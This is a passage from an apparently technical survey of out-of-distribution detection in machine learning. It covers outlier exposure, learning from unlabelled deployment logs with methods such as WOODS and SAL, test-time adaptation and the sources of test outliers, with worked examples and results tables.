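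The outliers had to be realistic and varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used in-distribution images with added noise as outliers, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and was no better at detecting anything else. Outliers from a generative adversarial network raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real photographs raised it to 97.2%. A CIFAR-100 classifier gained almost nothing from CIFAR-10 outliers, which came from only ten classes.

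When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, its area under the precision–recall curve was 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the Tiny Images photographs instead of the full set also made almost no difference. A moderate number of sufficiently different outliers therefore gave most of the benefit.

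Training on outliers also improved density models, which Hendrycks and colleagues trained to give outliers a lower likelihood than ID images. For a model of CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, but for detecting CIFAR-100 images it reached only 68.5%. After this training, the model's output no longer estimates the ID density, because it also depends on the outliers.

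### The score that outlier exposure learns

The loss trains one set of outputs for two purposes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what an ideal classifier would then output. Consider a single input x. ID data produce it with density p_in(x) and give it label y with probability p(y | x, in). Auxiliary data produce it with density p_aux(x), and the loss counts each such example as belonging equally to all K classes. The ID share of the training weight at x is

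w(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ p_aux(x)].

The classifier is therefore trying to match a blend of two targets. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the blend, so the ideal output is

f_y(x) = w(x) p(y | x, in) + [1 − w(x)]/K.

If c(x) is the highest of the class probabilities p(y | x, in), the MSP becomes

w(x)[c(x) − 1/K] + 1/K.

Here w(x) is the posterior probability that x is ID, calculated as if the auxiliary data were the real OOD data. Outlier exposure combines it with a classifier's ordinary confidence, c(x).

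A binary classifier trained to separate ID data from the collected outliers learns only w(x), the probability that x is ID. Another option is to add an "other" class for the outliers to the classifier for the known classes. That class has probability 1 − w(x), so using it as the score ranks inputs the same way as the binary classifier. Using the highest probability among the known classes instead gives w(x)c(x), where c(x) is the highest class probability given that x is ID.

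These scores can disagree. Suppose there are ten classes, and input A looks ID but could belong to either of two, while input B looks more like an outlier but clearly fits one.

| Score (higher means more likely ID) | A: w = 0.90, c = 0.50 | B: w = 0.55, c = 0.80 | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier, w | 0.90 | 0.55 | B |
| "Other" class with known-class confidence, wc | 0.45 | 0.44 | B |
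| Outlier exposure, w(c − 0.1) + 0.1 | 0.460 | 0.485 | A |

If the auxiliary data represent the real OOD data, w is the best possible score and the confidence term only distorts it. If they do not, the confidence term provides some protection because it does not depend on the outliers. However, the term can also give ID inputs low scores. An ID input that fits all ten classes equally well has c = 0.1, so outlier exposure gives it a score of 0.1, the lowest an outlier can get, for any value of w.

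### Large gains on far data, small ones on near data

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these methods in 2022 using the same small network and training schedule. They took the auxiliary outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The average covers seven test sets, four of which the table does not list separately.

| Method | Average of seven sets | House numbers | Faces | CIFAR-100 |
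|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 53.0% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 15.2% | 9.6% | 0.5% | 54.1% |
| "Other" class, its own probability | 18.8% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| "Other" class, known-class confidence | 16.5% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 55.2% |
| Separate binary classifier | 23.5% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 83.8% |

The improvement from outlier exposure varied widely between test sets. About 93% of the total came from house numbers, faces, classrooms and two kinds of noise. On CIFAR-100, which is near OOD data for CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell by only 6 points, and the methods that use w alone did worse than a classifier trained without outliers.

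With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, outlier exposure reduced the average FPR95 from 67.6% to 35.0%, but the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 80.6% to 84.6%. The separate binary classifier had an FPR95 of 96.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the 95% expected from guessing.

The formula for w suggests why near OOD data are so difficult. Suppose cats are one of ten equally common ID classes, and 5% of cat pictures have features that could equally belong to a fox. The region of feature space that cats and foxes share then contains 0.5% of the ID data. Suppose also that foxes are one of 1,000 equally common kinds of picture in the auxiliary set, and that all the fox pictures fall in this region. The region then contains 0.1% of the auxiliary data. With equal weights, w is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, so the ideal binary classifier accepts foxes.

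If every OOD input in deployment were a fox, the true likelihood ratio in the region would be 100/0.5 = 200, and a detector should flag foxes unless OOD inputs were very rare. The training set contained foxes, but they made up too small a share of it to have much effect. Far OOD data do not have this problem because, where there are almost no ID data, even a low density of outliers brings w close to zero.

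The network may also learn to recognise the source of the outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary detector and a classifier together on one network, the detector accepted only 0.04% of new OpenImages photographs but 54% of photographs from Tiny Images, the collection that supplied the CIFAR images. We would expect this if the detector relied partly on how each collection's makers chose, cropped and shrunk their pictures. Some Tiny Images photographs may also show CIFAR classes, so the figures are not conclusive evidence that it did.

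Outliers can improve a classifier's OOD detection without changing its loss. In the shared network, the classifier's loss used only ID data, but its confidence had an average FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for a classifier trained alone. The improvement must have come from the features shared with the detector.

Hendrycks and colleagues found an extra class less effective than the uniform target, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference when they trained the methods in the same way. Averaged over their five experiments, FPR95 was between 18% and 20% for outlier exposure, the extra class and the shared binary detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend wc as the safest score for a developer who does not know what outliers to expect.

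### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Most early work on small images took its outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Its creators withdrew the dataset after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out that it contained offensive images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used OpenImages in their main experiments, but also reported results with Tiny Images for comparison with earlier papers.

No single collection has replaced it. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for CIFAR-10, and a version of the larger ImageNet-21K for ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has only 200 classes, but that may be enough for far OOD data, since extra classes soon stopped helping in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues. Results from 2018 and 2026 may differ because of the outliers as well as the method, so readers cannot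 compare them directly.

### Choosing and altering the outliers

If most auxiliary outliers are too easy, a developer can give more weight to the ones that the classifier mistakes for ID data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this improved detection of the hardest test outliers but slightly worsened detection of noise. Mining for the most ID-like outliers can also select ID data that was included in the auxiliary set by mistake.

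For text, they edited the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ID data, which improved detection significantly. They warn that without this step, the network may learn to tell the two collections apart by simple cues. This may have happened with the Wikipedia text in the experiment by Larson and colleagues.

Another approach is to alter the outliers. MixOE blends the pixels of outliers with those of ID images. DivOE makes a small adversarial change to each outlier, meaning one chosen to make the model do as badly as possible, and then trains on the result. The general idea is to prepare for the worst shift of the auxiliary distribution within some distance ρ:

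minimise over f the maximum, over all Q within ρ of P_aux, of E_Q[loss of f].

As with the worst-case error bounds for shifted data, this protects the model only if the real OOD distribution is within ρ of the assumed one, which the developer cannot check. A larger ρ makes this condition more likely to hold but may include shifts that turn outliers into ID data. Training also finds only an approximate maximum.

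Shen and colleagues compared several of these methods with their own, RecOE. The table gives average FPR95.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis score on normalised features, no outliers | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Plain outlier exposure | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| POEM (mining near the boundary) | 17.8% | 67.8% |
| MixOE (blending) | 13.6% | 70.1% |
| DivOE (adversarial changes) | 11.7% | 60.1% |
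| RecOE | 4.4% | 36.3% |

DivOE improved on plain outlier exposure by about 2 points on each dataset. Mining made detection worse on both, and blending helped only slightly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a distance score that uses no outliers beat every outlier method except RecOE. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the networks trained with outliers also classified ImageNet images more accurately (about 76% for plain outlier exposure, compared with 69%).

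RecOE uses the outliers to shape the features instead of the class probabilities. It learns one set of directions along which ID features vary and another for outlier features, then measures how much of an input's feature vector each set fails to reproduce. Suppose, for simplicity, that ID features vary only along the horizontal axis and outlier features only along the vertical one. For the vector (0.6, 0.8), the squared error is 0.8² = 0.64 using the horizontal axis and 0.6² = 0.36 using the vertical axis. The error is smaller with the outlier axis, so the detector treats the input as OOD.

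This method outperformed earlier ones on near OOD data. On ImageNet, its FPR95 was 41.2% on near data and 31.5% on far data, compared with 63.3% and 49.8% for the best rival on near data. Modelling how the outliers vary accounted for only a minor part of the benefit. A version that used only the ID directions had an FPR95 of 38.2%, about 2 points higher than the full method, while a version that used only the outlier directions had 76.6%.

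Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an image's source did not indicate whether it was an outlier. They used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, and tested on the same OOD collections as before. RecOE had an FPR95 of 63.6% and an AUROC of 80.8%, compared with 69.2% and 85.8% for plain outlier exposure. RecOE was therefore better at the usual threshold but worse at ranking inputs overall.

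They interpret the result as evidence that RecOE does not rely solely on a diverse auxiliary set, which is a generous reading of a 5-point loss in AUROC. They report no results for a detector trained without outliers in this experiment, so it is unclear how much the outliers helped. FPR95 was much higher than in the main ImageNet experiment, but both the ID classes and the outliers changed, and either change could be responsible.

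### Outliers for summarising and translating text

Models that write summaries or translations do not assign inputs to classes, so a detector needs another score. One option is to average the feature vectors of a text's tokens and measure how far this average is from the ID data. *AP-OOD* shows how averaging can hide an outlier. Suppose every ID text has two tokens, with features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every OOD text has two tokens, with features near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0).

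The paper's detector uses a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens that point in a learned direction. In the direction (1, 1), the two ID tokens have values of 2 and −2. Softmax turns these into weights of 98% and 2%, for a weighted average of 1.93. Both OOD tokens have a value of 0, so their average is 0 and the detector can tell the texts apart. If auxiliary outliers are available, training also increases their distance from the ID data.

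The detector had an average FPR95 of 4.7% without training on outliers when used with a model trained to summarise BBC articles. Training on 10,000 pieces of web text reduced this to 0.1%. For two of the four test sets, eight auxiliary examples were enough for nearly perfect detection. The 4.7% figure also depended partly on outliers, because the researchers used auxiliary text to choose the detector's settings.

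Results for a model that translates English into French were less consistent, even with 100,000 auxiliary examples from a large web collection. The table gives FPR95 for detectors that use the features of the English input.

| OOD text | No outliers in training | 100,000 outliers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Film subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| News, 2014 test set | 95.1% | 63.2% |
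| Computing | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| Medical | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Law | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Average of eight sets | 75.3% | 49.4% |

Training on the outliers improved the average, but a hospital would be worse off with the trained detector at this threshold. AUROC for medical text stayed at about 80%, so detection worsened mainly for the OOD texts that most resemble ID ones. The same reversal appeared when the detector used features of the French output. The paper acknowledges that the choice of auxiliary data determines the boundary, which may not suit the outliers met in use. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern, that training on outliers can bias a detector towards the types it has seen, and gives it as a reason to prefer scores that need no retraining.

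### A few labelled outliers

A factory may have a few cracked parts and no large collection of other defects. Training a detector on the cracked parts could make it worse. For example, suppose normal parts have two independent measurements, each distributed as N(0,1), and the cracked parts have the same spread but are centred at (4, 0).

The likelihood ratio for these defects is exp(4x₁ − 8), so an ideal classifier uses only the first measurement. A detector built without examples of defects could instead flag parts far from the origin in any direction. The table shows the share of defects each detects when it wrongly flags 5% of normal parts.

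| Centre of the defects met in use | Trained on the known defects | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), the known kind | 99% | 96% |
| (0, 4) | 5% | 96% |
| (−4, 0) | about 0% | 96% |

Training on the known kind of defect improves its detection by 3 points but makes the detector useless for the other two kinds. More examples of the known kind would not help, because the classifier is already ideal for the defects it has seen.

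*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) found that a few outliers can be very useful. Its main test treats images of one class as normal and those of every other class as anomalies. An ordinary binary classifier trained with 256 random outlier images beat the best earlier methods on ImageNet. With a single well-chosen outlier, AUROC was 79.3%. A developer without other outliers to test on would find it hard to know which image to choose.

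Most of this difference probably comes from how the training outliers relate to the test anomalies. Liznerski and colleagues trained on 256 random photographs from a broad collection and tested on photographs of other everyday subjects. The training sample was small, but it was varied and contained roughly the right kind of data. By contrast, the factory's cracked parts all have the same defect. In the two-measurement example, if the training defects were spread evenly in a ring around the origin, an ideal classifier would use distance from the origin and detect all three kinds.

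Their less successful experiments support this explanation. Random photographs were not very informative outliers for close-up textures or small manufacturing defects. The experiments also needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes, which is closer to the case of an assistant with 150 intents.

The shape of the accepted region matters too. An ordinary binary classifier draws a flat boundary through its features, so it accepts everything on one side, however far away. Liznerski and colleagues compared it with a network that assigns x a probability of being normal equal to

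exp(−‖φ(x)‖²),

where φ(x) is the feature vector. The loss draws normal inputs towards the origin and pushes outliers away in any direction, so the accepted region in feature space is a ball. This method did better than the binary classifier when there were fewer than 32 outliers or when the outliers were uninformative. On simple images of digits and clothing, it was competitive with just one outlier, while the binary classifier needed many.

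A closed region reduces the bias towards known defects but cannot remove it, because the network learns its features from the same outliers. If cracks are the only defects in training, training does little to make the network keep information about colour, and the network may map a discoloured part near the origin with the normal ones.

Liznerski and colleagues also tried a method that uses no outlier images. They gave CLIP two descriptions, "a photo of a [normal class]" and "a photo of something". An image received a higher anomaly score if it matched the second description better. The method set a new record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although CLIP's 400 million training images may include many of the subjects that count as anomalies in these tests.

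A developer with several kinds of labelled defect can check for bias by leaving one kind out of training. If the detector finds fewer defects of that kind after training on the others than it did before, the labelled examples have made it worse at detecting unfamiliar defects.

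## Using unlabelled data from deployment

Outliers from another dataset can differ in unknown ways from those a detector will receive in deployment. Only data recorded during deployment can contain the real OOD inputs in their real proportions. For example, after a month of service, a bank has a log of everything customers asked its assistant, including requests the assistant doesn't support. The bank doesn't have to invent examples of unsupported requests, but the ones in the log aren't labelled.

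The log is a sample from the mixture defined earlier, here written as

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out.

The developer also has a sample from P_in, but knows neither π nor P_out.

### What the mixture leaves open

Even perfect knowledge of P_wild and P_in does not determine P_out. Suppose ID inputs are a or b with equal probability, and the wild data contain a, b and c with frequencies 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Two explanations fit these frequencies exactly:

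| OOD share π | ID contribution to a, b, c | OOD contribution to a, b, c | P_out over a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 50% | 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

Every other value of π between 20% and 100% also fits. Each value implies that a different share of the OOD data looks exactly like ID data. For example, when π is 50%, 60% of OOD inputs are split equally between a and b, as in the ID data.

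The answer becomes unique if P_out contains no such hidden share of P_in, meaning that it is not itself a mixture of P_in and something else. The likelihood ratio r(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) must then come arbitrarily close to zero somewhere in the ID data. Dividing the mixture by p_in gives

p_wild(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π r(x),

so the lowest value of this ratio is 1 − π. In the example it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which gives π = 20%. Subtracting the ID contribution leaves only c.

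This condition is much weaker than disjoint supports. OOD inputs could be b half the time, as long as they were never a. The tight cluster N(0, 0.1²) also satisfies it for ID data from N(0,1), because its density becomes negligible relative to the ID density far from zero. The wider distribution N(0, 2²) does not satisfy it, because its likelihood ratio to the ID density, 0.5 exp(3x²/8), never falls below one half. A developer who assumed the condition in this case would estimate half the true OOD share, and could not detect the mistake from the data because both shares fit them. Without the condition, the calculation gives only a lower bound on π.

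### Ranking inputs without labels

A detector can rank inputs correctly even if these questions remain open. For any π above zero, p_wild/p_in rises with r(x), so an ideal classifier trained to tell ID data from wild data ranks inputs the same way as one trained on a clean OOD sample. Under both explanations in the table, c is the most suspicious input, and a and b tie.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) studied this problem in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, and Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, extended their approach to neural networks. The goal is to accept as few wild inputs as possible while wrongly flagging at most a share α of ID inputs. If a rule flags a share R_in of ID inputs and accepts a share R_out of OOD inputs, it accepts a share

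A = π R_out + (1 − π)(1 − R_in)

of wild inputs. Among rules with the same R_in, the one with the lowest A therefore has the lowest R_out, whatever π is. This reduces the problem to ordinary classification with two labelled sets, "ID" and "wild".

A developer can compare finished detectors in the same way. If two detectors have the same false-alarm rate on ID data, the one that flags more of the log catches more outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues propose choosing a detector's settings this way, although in their experiments they used known outliers to choose them.

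The log does not show how many outliers a detector misses. Suppose the detector flags 5% of ID data and 14% of the log. If π, the fraction of outliers in the log, is 10%, it misses 5% of outliers, but if π is 20%, it misses half of them.

The comparison is also noisier when outliers are rare. For the tight cluster, r(x) is about 8.8 at x = 0.05. With π at 10%, the ratio of wild to ID density there is about twice the ratio for inputs that are never OOD. With π at 1%, it is only 9% higher. Accordingly, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove an error bound that contains a sampling error divided by π. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so keeping the same guarantee when π falls from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as much data, both ID and wild.

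### WOODS

WOODS, a method by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains one network to classify ID inputs and detect outliers. The network flags inputs whose energy score is above zero. Training minimises the share of wild inputs the network accepts, subject to limits on the share of ID inputs it flags and on its classification loss. The method replaces the yes-or-no counts with smooth approximations to allow training by gradient descent.

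The limit on false alarms keeps the network from flagging every input in the log. The augmented Lagrangian method enforces the limits by adding a penalty for breaking each one and increasing that penalty if the network is still over the limit at the end of a pass through the data. Outlier exposure has no such safeguard, so applying it to a log trains the classifier to be uncertain about every input, including the ID ones.

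The main experiment used CIFAR-100 as the ID data, and 10% of the wild data were OOD images. The average FPR95 was 18.9% for outlier exposure, 11.5% for WOODS, and 7.8% for a variant that detects outliers with a small separate network. The best detector without wild data, the Mahalanobis score, had 59.6%.

The constraint helps most when the wild data are mainly ID. When the wild data were all outliers from a varied collection of web photographs, outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 44.3% on new photographs from that collection, slightly better than the 45.6% for WOODS. When only 5% of the wild data were outliers, WOODS did better, with an FPR95 of 62.5% compared with 75.3% for outlier exposure.

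### SAL

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first try to pick the outliers out of the log and then train on them. Their method, SAL (short for "separate and learn"), uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each of the network's parameters would change its loss on an input. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on labelled ID data and average its gradients over those data. This average is the reference gradient.
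2. Compute a gradient for each wild input, using the classifier's predicted label as if it were correct, and subtract the reference gradient.
3. Find the direction v along which these differences are largest overall, the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them. Each input's filtering score is the square of its difference's component along v.
4. Treat inputs with scores above a threshold as candidate outliers and train a classifier to separate them from the ID data. The threshold can be one that 95% of ID inputs fall below.

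For example, suppose gradients have two components. After subtraction, 90 ID inputs have differences of length 0.2 in random directions, and ten outliers each have a difference of (3, 4). The ID inputs contribute a total of about 1.8 to the sum of squares in any direction, while the outliers contribute 250 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The top singular vector therefore lies almost exactly along the outliers' direction. Each outlier scores about 25, and no ID input scores above 0.04.

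A single direction can miss a smaller group of outliers. If ten outliers have a difference of (5, 0) and four have (0, 5), the top singular vector is close to (1, 0), and the four get scores near zero. Computing a separate direction for each predicted class, as Du and colleagues do, reduces this risk. They also averaged the scores over several directions, but FPR95 rose from 5.7% with one direction to 7.8% with six when the outliers were texture pictures. Those outliers all came from one collection, so the result is weak evidence about logs that contain several unrelated kinds of outlier.

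### The guarantee for SAL

Du and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 89%, the risk of the trained detector is at most

best achievable risk + [3.5L/(1 − δ)] δ + [9(1 − π)Lβ/(π(1 − δ)T)] R* + sampling error.

Here the risk is the detector's average loss on ID data plus its average loss on OOD data, and L is its largest possible loss on a single input. The filter has threshold T, and δ is an upper bound on the share of outliers it misses when data are plentiful. The lowest loss any classifier in the model family can achieve on ID data is R*, and β is an upper bound on how fast gradients change with the parameters.

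The theorem assumes bounded parameters and losses with smoothly changing gradients. It also assumes that a classifier's predicted label never gives a higher loss than another label, which is true of the usual classification loss. The most important assumption is that, for every classifier with a low ID loss, the average gradient on wild data differs from the average on ID data by more than some ζ. If

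ζ ≥ 2.011 √(8βR*) + 1.011 √π,

then δ is zero. Du and colleagues treat R* as zero, which is reasonable for large networks, and report that the condition held with textures as the outliers for every π they tried from 5% to 100%.

Rarer outliers must have an average gradient further from the ID average to meet the condition, because ζ shrinks faster than √π as the OOD share π falls. The wild data are a mixture, so their average gradient differs from the ID average by πD, where D is the difference between the OOD and ID averages. With R* at zero, the condition becomes D ≥ 1.011/√π, which requires a D of about 3.2 at an OOD share of 10% and 10.1 at 1%.

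The required number of wild inputs also grows quickly as the OOD share, π, gets small. When the condition holds, the required number is proportional to the number of parameters divided by π⁴(1 − π). The factor 1/π⁴ alone is 10,000 when π is 10% and 100 million when π is 1%. The theorem explains why the method can work, but it gives no guarantee for datasets of the size used in the experiments.

### Where the outliers in the tests came from

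On CIFAR-100 with π at 10%, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.88%. Du and colleagues compare this with 7.80% for the WOODS variant with the separate network. Most of the difference comes from Places365, a collection of scenes, where FPR95 was 29.6% with WOODS and 3.5% with SAL.

In these tests, the wild outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers. For example, a detector tested on house numbers had trained on a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and other house numbers. The researchers built a new mixture and trained a new detector for each of the five test sets, so the averages are taken over five specialised detectors.

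Katz-Samuels and colleagues also trained the original version of WOODS with the web photographs as the wild outliers and tested it on the same five sets. The table compares FPR95 for CIFAR-100, again with π at 10%.

| Test outliers | Wild outliers from the same dataset | Wild outliers from web photographs |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.5% | 71.7% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.9% | 15.0% |
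| Textures | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 11.5% | 54.3% |

The average in the last column is only about 5 points better than the Mahalanobis score without wild data. Even on new web photographs from the collection that supplied its wild outliers, WOODS had an FPR95 of 55.5%. House numbers all look alike, so a detector can learn what they have in common from a few thousand unlabelled examples. Learning from a varied collection is harder, and real unsupported requests are probably varied too.

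SAL handled a change of source better than WOODS on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 7.5% on the five sets, compared with 9.6%. On CIFAR-100, Du and colleagues tested SAL with cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet, using one as the wild outliers and the other for testing. FPR95 was 19% on the cropped images and 43% on the resized ones, so a difference in image processing may be enough to make detection much harder.

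Near-OOD data remained difficult even when the wild and test outliers came from the same source. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 supplying both sets of outliers, SAL had an FPR95 of 24.5% and WOODS had 38.9%.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested WOODS on photographs of apple leaves with five disease labels. The wild data were about half leaves and half ImageNet-O images. On the test outliers, FPR95 was 86% for cars, 60% for textures and 85% for flowers, compared with 94% to 100% for an ordinary classifier's confidence.

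The change of source explains at most part of these poor results. When Shah labelled the same ImageNet-O images as outliers and trained a classifier with an extra class for them, FPR95 was at most 0.1% on all three test sets, so much of the difficulty came from losing the labels or from training with the constraints. In early runs, the penalty for false alarms grew until it destabilised training, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty and loosen the limit on false alarms from 5% to 10%. This is one researcher's work on one dataset with limited tuning, but a developer with a log and no labelled outliers would have trouble noticing that the settings were wrong.

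### When outliers are rare

Neither WOODS nor SAL has published results here for an OOD share below 5%. A filter that passes a fixed share of ID data works much less well below that level. Suppose a log contains 10,000 inputs and the filter passes 5% of the ID ones. Even if it also passes every outlier, the candidates would be:

| OOD share π | ID inputs passed | Outliers passed, at most | Outliers among candidates, at most |
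|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 450 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 1% | 495 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.1% | about 500 | 10 | 2% |

Real filters also miss outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, textures as the outliers and π at 10%, SAL's filter missed 30% of outliers and wrongly selected 3.7% of ID inputs as candidate outliers. From 10,000 inputs, it would select 700 outliers and 333 ID inputs. With π at 5%, it missed 37% of outliers and selected 3.1% of ID inputs, so only about half of the candidates were outliers.

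The final detector still had an FPR95 of about 5.8% in both cases, because training on the outliers the filter found let it recognise similar ones the filter missed. For the same reason, training on the candidates worked better than using the filtering score alone as a detector, which gave an average FPR95 of 33.6% across the five test sets.

Mistaken candidates are the ID inputs that the filter scores as most unusual, so they do more harm to the ranking than a random sample of ID data, which would only dilute the outliers. At an OOD share of 1%, most of the training signal would teach the detector to reject unusual ID inputs, which the filter could already do.

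A stricter threshold could help. If it passed only 0.1% of ID data, about ten of the 9,900 ID inputs would remain, and 50 detected outliers would make up five sixths of the candidates. But these would be the 50 most extreme outliers, so the detector would have to generalise from them to the less obvious ones.

### Sorting the log by meaning

The wild data in most of these experiments combined two datasets, so a network could separate them by photographic style alone. Semantically coherent OOD detection counts an unlabelled image as ID if it shows a known class, whichever dataset it came from. For example, a cat photo from a web collection is ID for a classifier with a cat class. The test outliers may also belong to classes that never occur in the unlabelled data.

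Earlier methods for this task group labelled and unlabelled images into clusters. If labelled examples of one class make up more than a set share of a cluster, they assign its unlabelled images to that class. They treat all other unlabelled images as outliers. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this sorting introduces many errors early in training, when the network's features are still poor. The errors make the features worse, which makes the next round of sorting worse.

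Peng and colleagues' alternative uses energy to sort unlabelled images: it assigns low-energy images to the class the network predicts, labels high-energy images as outliers, and leaves the rest out of training. After a warm-up period, they set both thresholds from the energies of the labelled images, for example at chosen percentiles. They also train the network to place images of the same class close together, treating all the selected outliers as one class, and then retrain it on the selected images. They report a significant improvement over earlier methods on two standard benchmarks.

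Leaving out uncertain images makes both groups purer, but it also removes many near-OOD images. If outliers are rare, ID images can still outnumber them in the group of supposed outliers, because a threshold set at a percentile of the labelled data puts a roughly fixed share of ID images in that group.

### Changes after the log ends

A log represents future OOD inputs only if they resemble past ones. A detector trained on last month's log may handle requests about a newly launched product no better than one trained without that log. The mismatch could be like the one in the WOODS experiment, where web photographs were a poor substitute for house numbers.

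Changes in the ID data cause a different error, because the mixture formula assumes that the ID part of the log has the same distribution as the training data. Suppose a log of 10,000 requests contains 100 unsupported ones and 1,000 supported ones with wording that doesn't appear in the training data. An ideal classifier that separates training data from the log would flag all 1,100. Its false-alarm rate on held-out training data would look normal, because those data don't contain the new wording either.

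SCONE, a later extension of WOODS, allows for such changes by adding a margin to the energy constraint, so that the detector does not reject familiar classes just because they look different. Shah did not test it on apple leaves because training already altered the photographs heavily, and altering them further made the plants unrecognisable.

People can correct some of these errors by labelling the inputs a detector flags. In the example with 1% outliers, suppose the filter flags 70 of the 100 outliers and the 495 ID inputs. A person could find those 70 by reading 565 requests instead of 10,000. Retraining on them would improve detection of similar requests, but the other 30 would stay among the accepted inputs, which is the selection bias described earlier.

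Reading a random sample of the accepted inputs helps correct this bias. If somebody also reads 500 of the 9,435 accepted requests, each outlier among them represents about 19 in the log. The estimate of the number missed is right on average but very noisy, because the sample would contain an average of 1.6 outliers and, about one time in five, none.

### Adapting during use

Some detectors keep learning from unlabelled inputs as they arrive, which is called test-time adaptation. A detector might treat inputs it confidently accepts as new ID data and inputs it confidently flags as new outliers, then update its score or threshold. It can then adapt to changes in traffic without waiting for a new log, but it relies on its own predictions instead of labels.

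Suppose ID data follow N(0,1) and a detector accepts inputs within 2 units of a centre that starts at zero. After accepting an input x, it replaces the centre c with 0.99c + 0.01x. If ID inputs gradually shift, the centre follows them. But if 100 OOD inputs arrive in a row at 1.9, the detector accepts them all and the centre moves to about 1.2. The detector would then accept an OOD input at 3, which it would have flagged at the start, and would flag about 21% of ordinary ID inputs.

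Slower updates would reduce this risk but also make the detector slower to follow real changes. As a partial check, the developer could retest the detector on a fixed set of labelled ID inputs, which would reveal the 21% false-alarm rate, and then undo the update. But if the ID data had really shifted, the same test could produce false alarms on inputs that customers no longer send. The fixed set also contains no outliers, so the test would not show that the detector had begun to accept inputs at 3.

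## How detectors are tested on unknown data

A developer can measure a detector's false alarms with ID data alone, but needs OOD data to measure its misses. The shortage of representative OOD samples therefore affects testing as much as training.

### Where test outliers come from

Lang and colleagues find that test outliers in text research come from annotators, hidden classes of an existing dataset, or other datasets. Image researchers use the same sources, and each source has its own bias.

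Annotators wrote the unsupported requests in CLINC150, and other teams have since collected more. ROSTD, for example, adds about 4,000 OOD requests to an existing dialogue dataset. Such requests can be close to what users ask, but they depend on what annotators imagine and on the labelling rules. In STAR, a dataset of longer dialogues, the OOD category includes turns that annotators marked as ambiguous. Including these turns probably favours confidence scores, which are low when a request could fit several known intents, but detecting ambiguity is a different problem from detecting a clear request for something unsupported.

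Hiding some of a dataset's classes takes very little effort. A researcher can train a classifier on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and use the other four as outliers. All the pictures come from one collection, so the detector can't succeed by recognising the source. But the test is small, and its difficulty depends on which of the 210 possible sets of four classes the researcher hides. The hidden classes are also ones that somebody thought worth collecting. If a bank hides "transfer money" from its assistant's list of intents, it tests the detector on thousands of clear, common requests, while real unsupported requests are more likely to be rare and odd.

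Other datasets supply many outliers, but these usually differ from the ID data in more than subject matter. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image detectors, excludes two popular test sets because resizing had left visible artefacts that made detection trivial. One of them, a resized version of the LSUN scenes, also appears in the WOODS results, with an FPR95 of 0.4%.

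Differences between datasets can change which method looks best. Lang and colleagues cite a study in which pretrained language models detected OOD text better without fine-tuning on the ID data than with it when the ID and OOD texts were very different, as texts from separate datasets often are. The same models might not have done best in a test with hidden classes.

Researchers can also choose outliers that are hard to detect. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images selected because a ResNet-50 classifier gave them high confidence. A detector that uses a similar network's confidence scores is bound to do badly on these images, but one that uses a network that makes different mistakes has an advantage.

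### Known objects in the test sets

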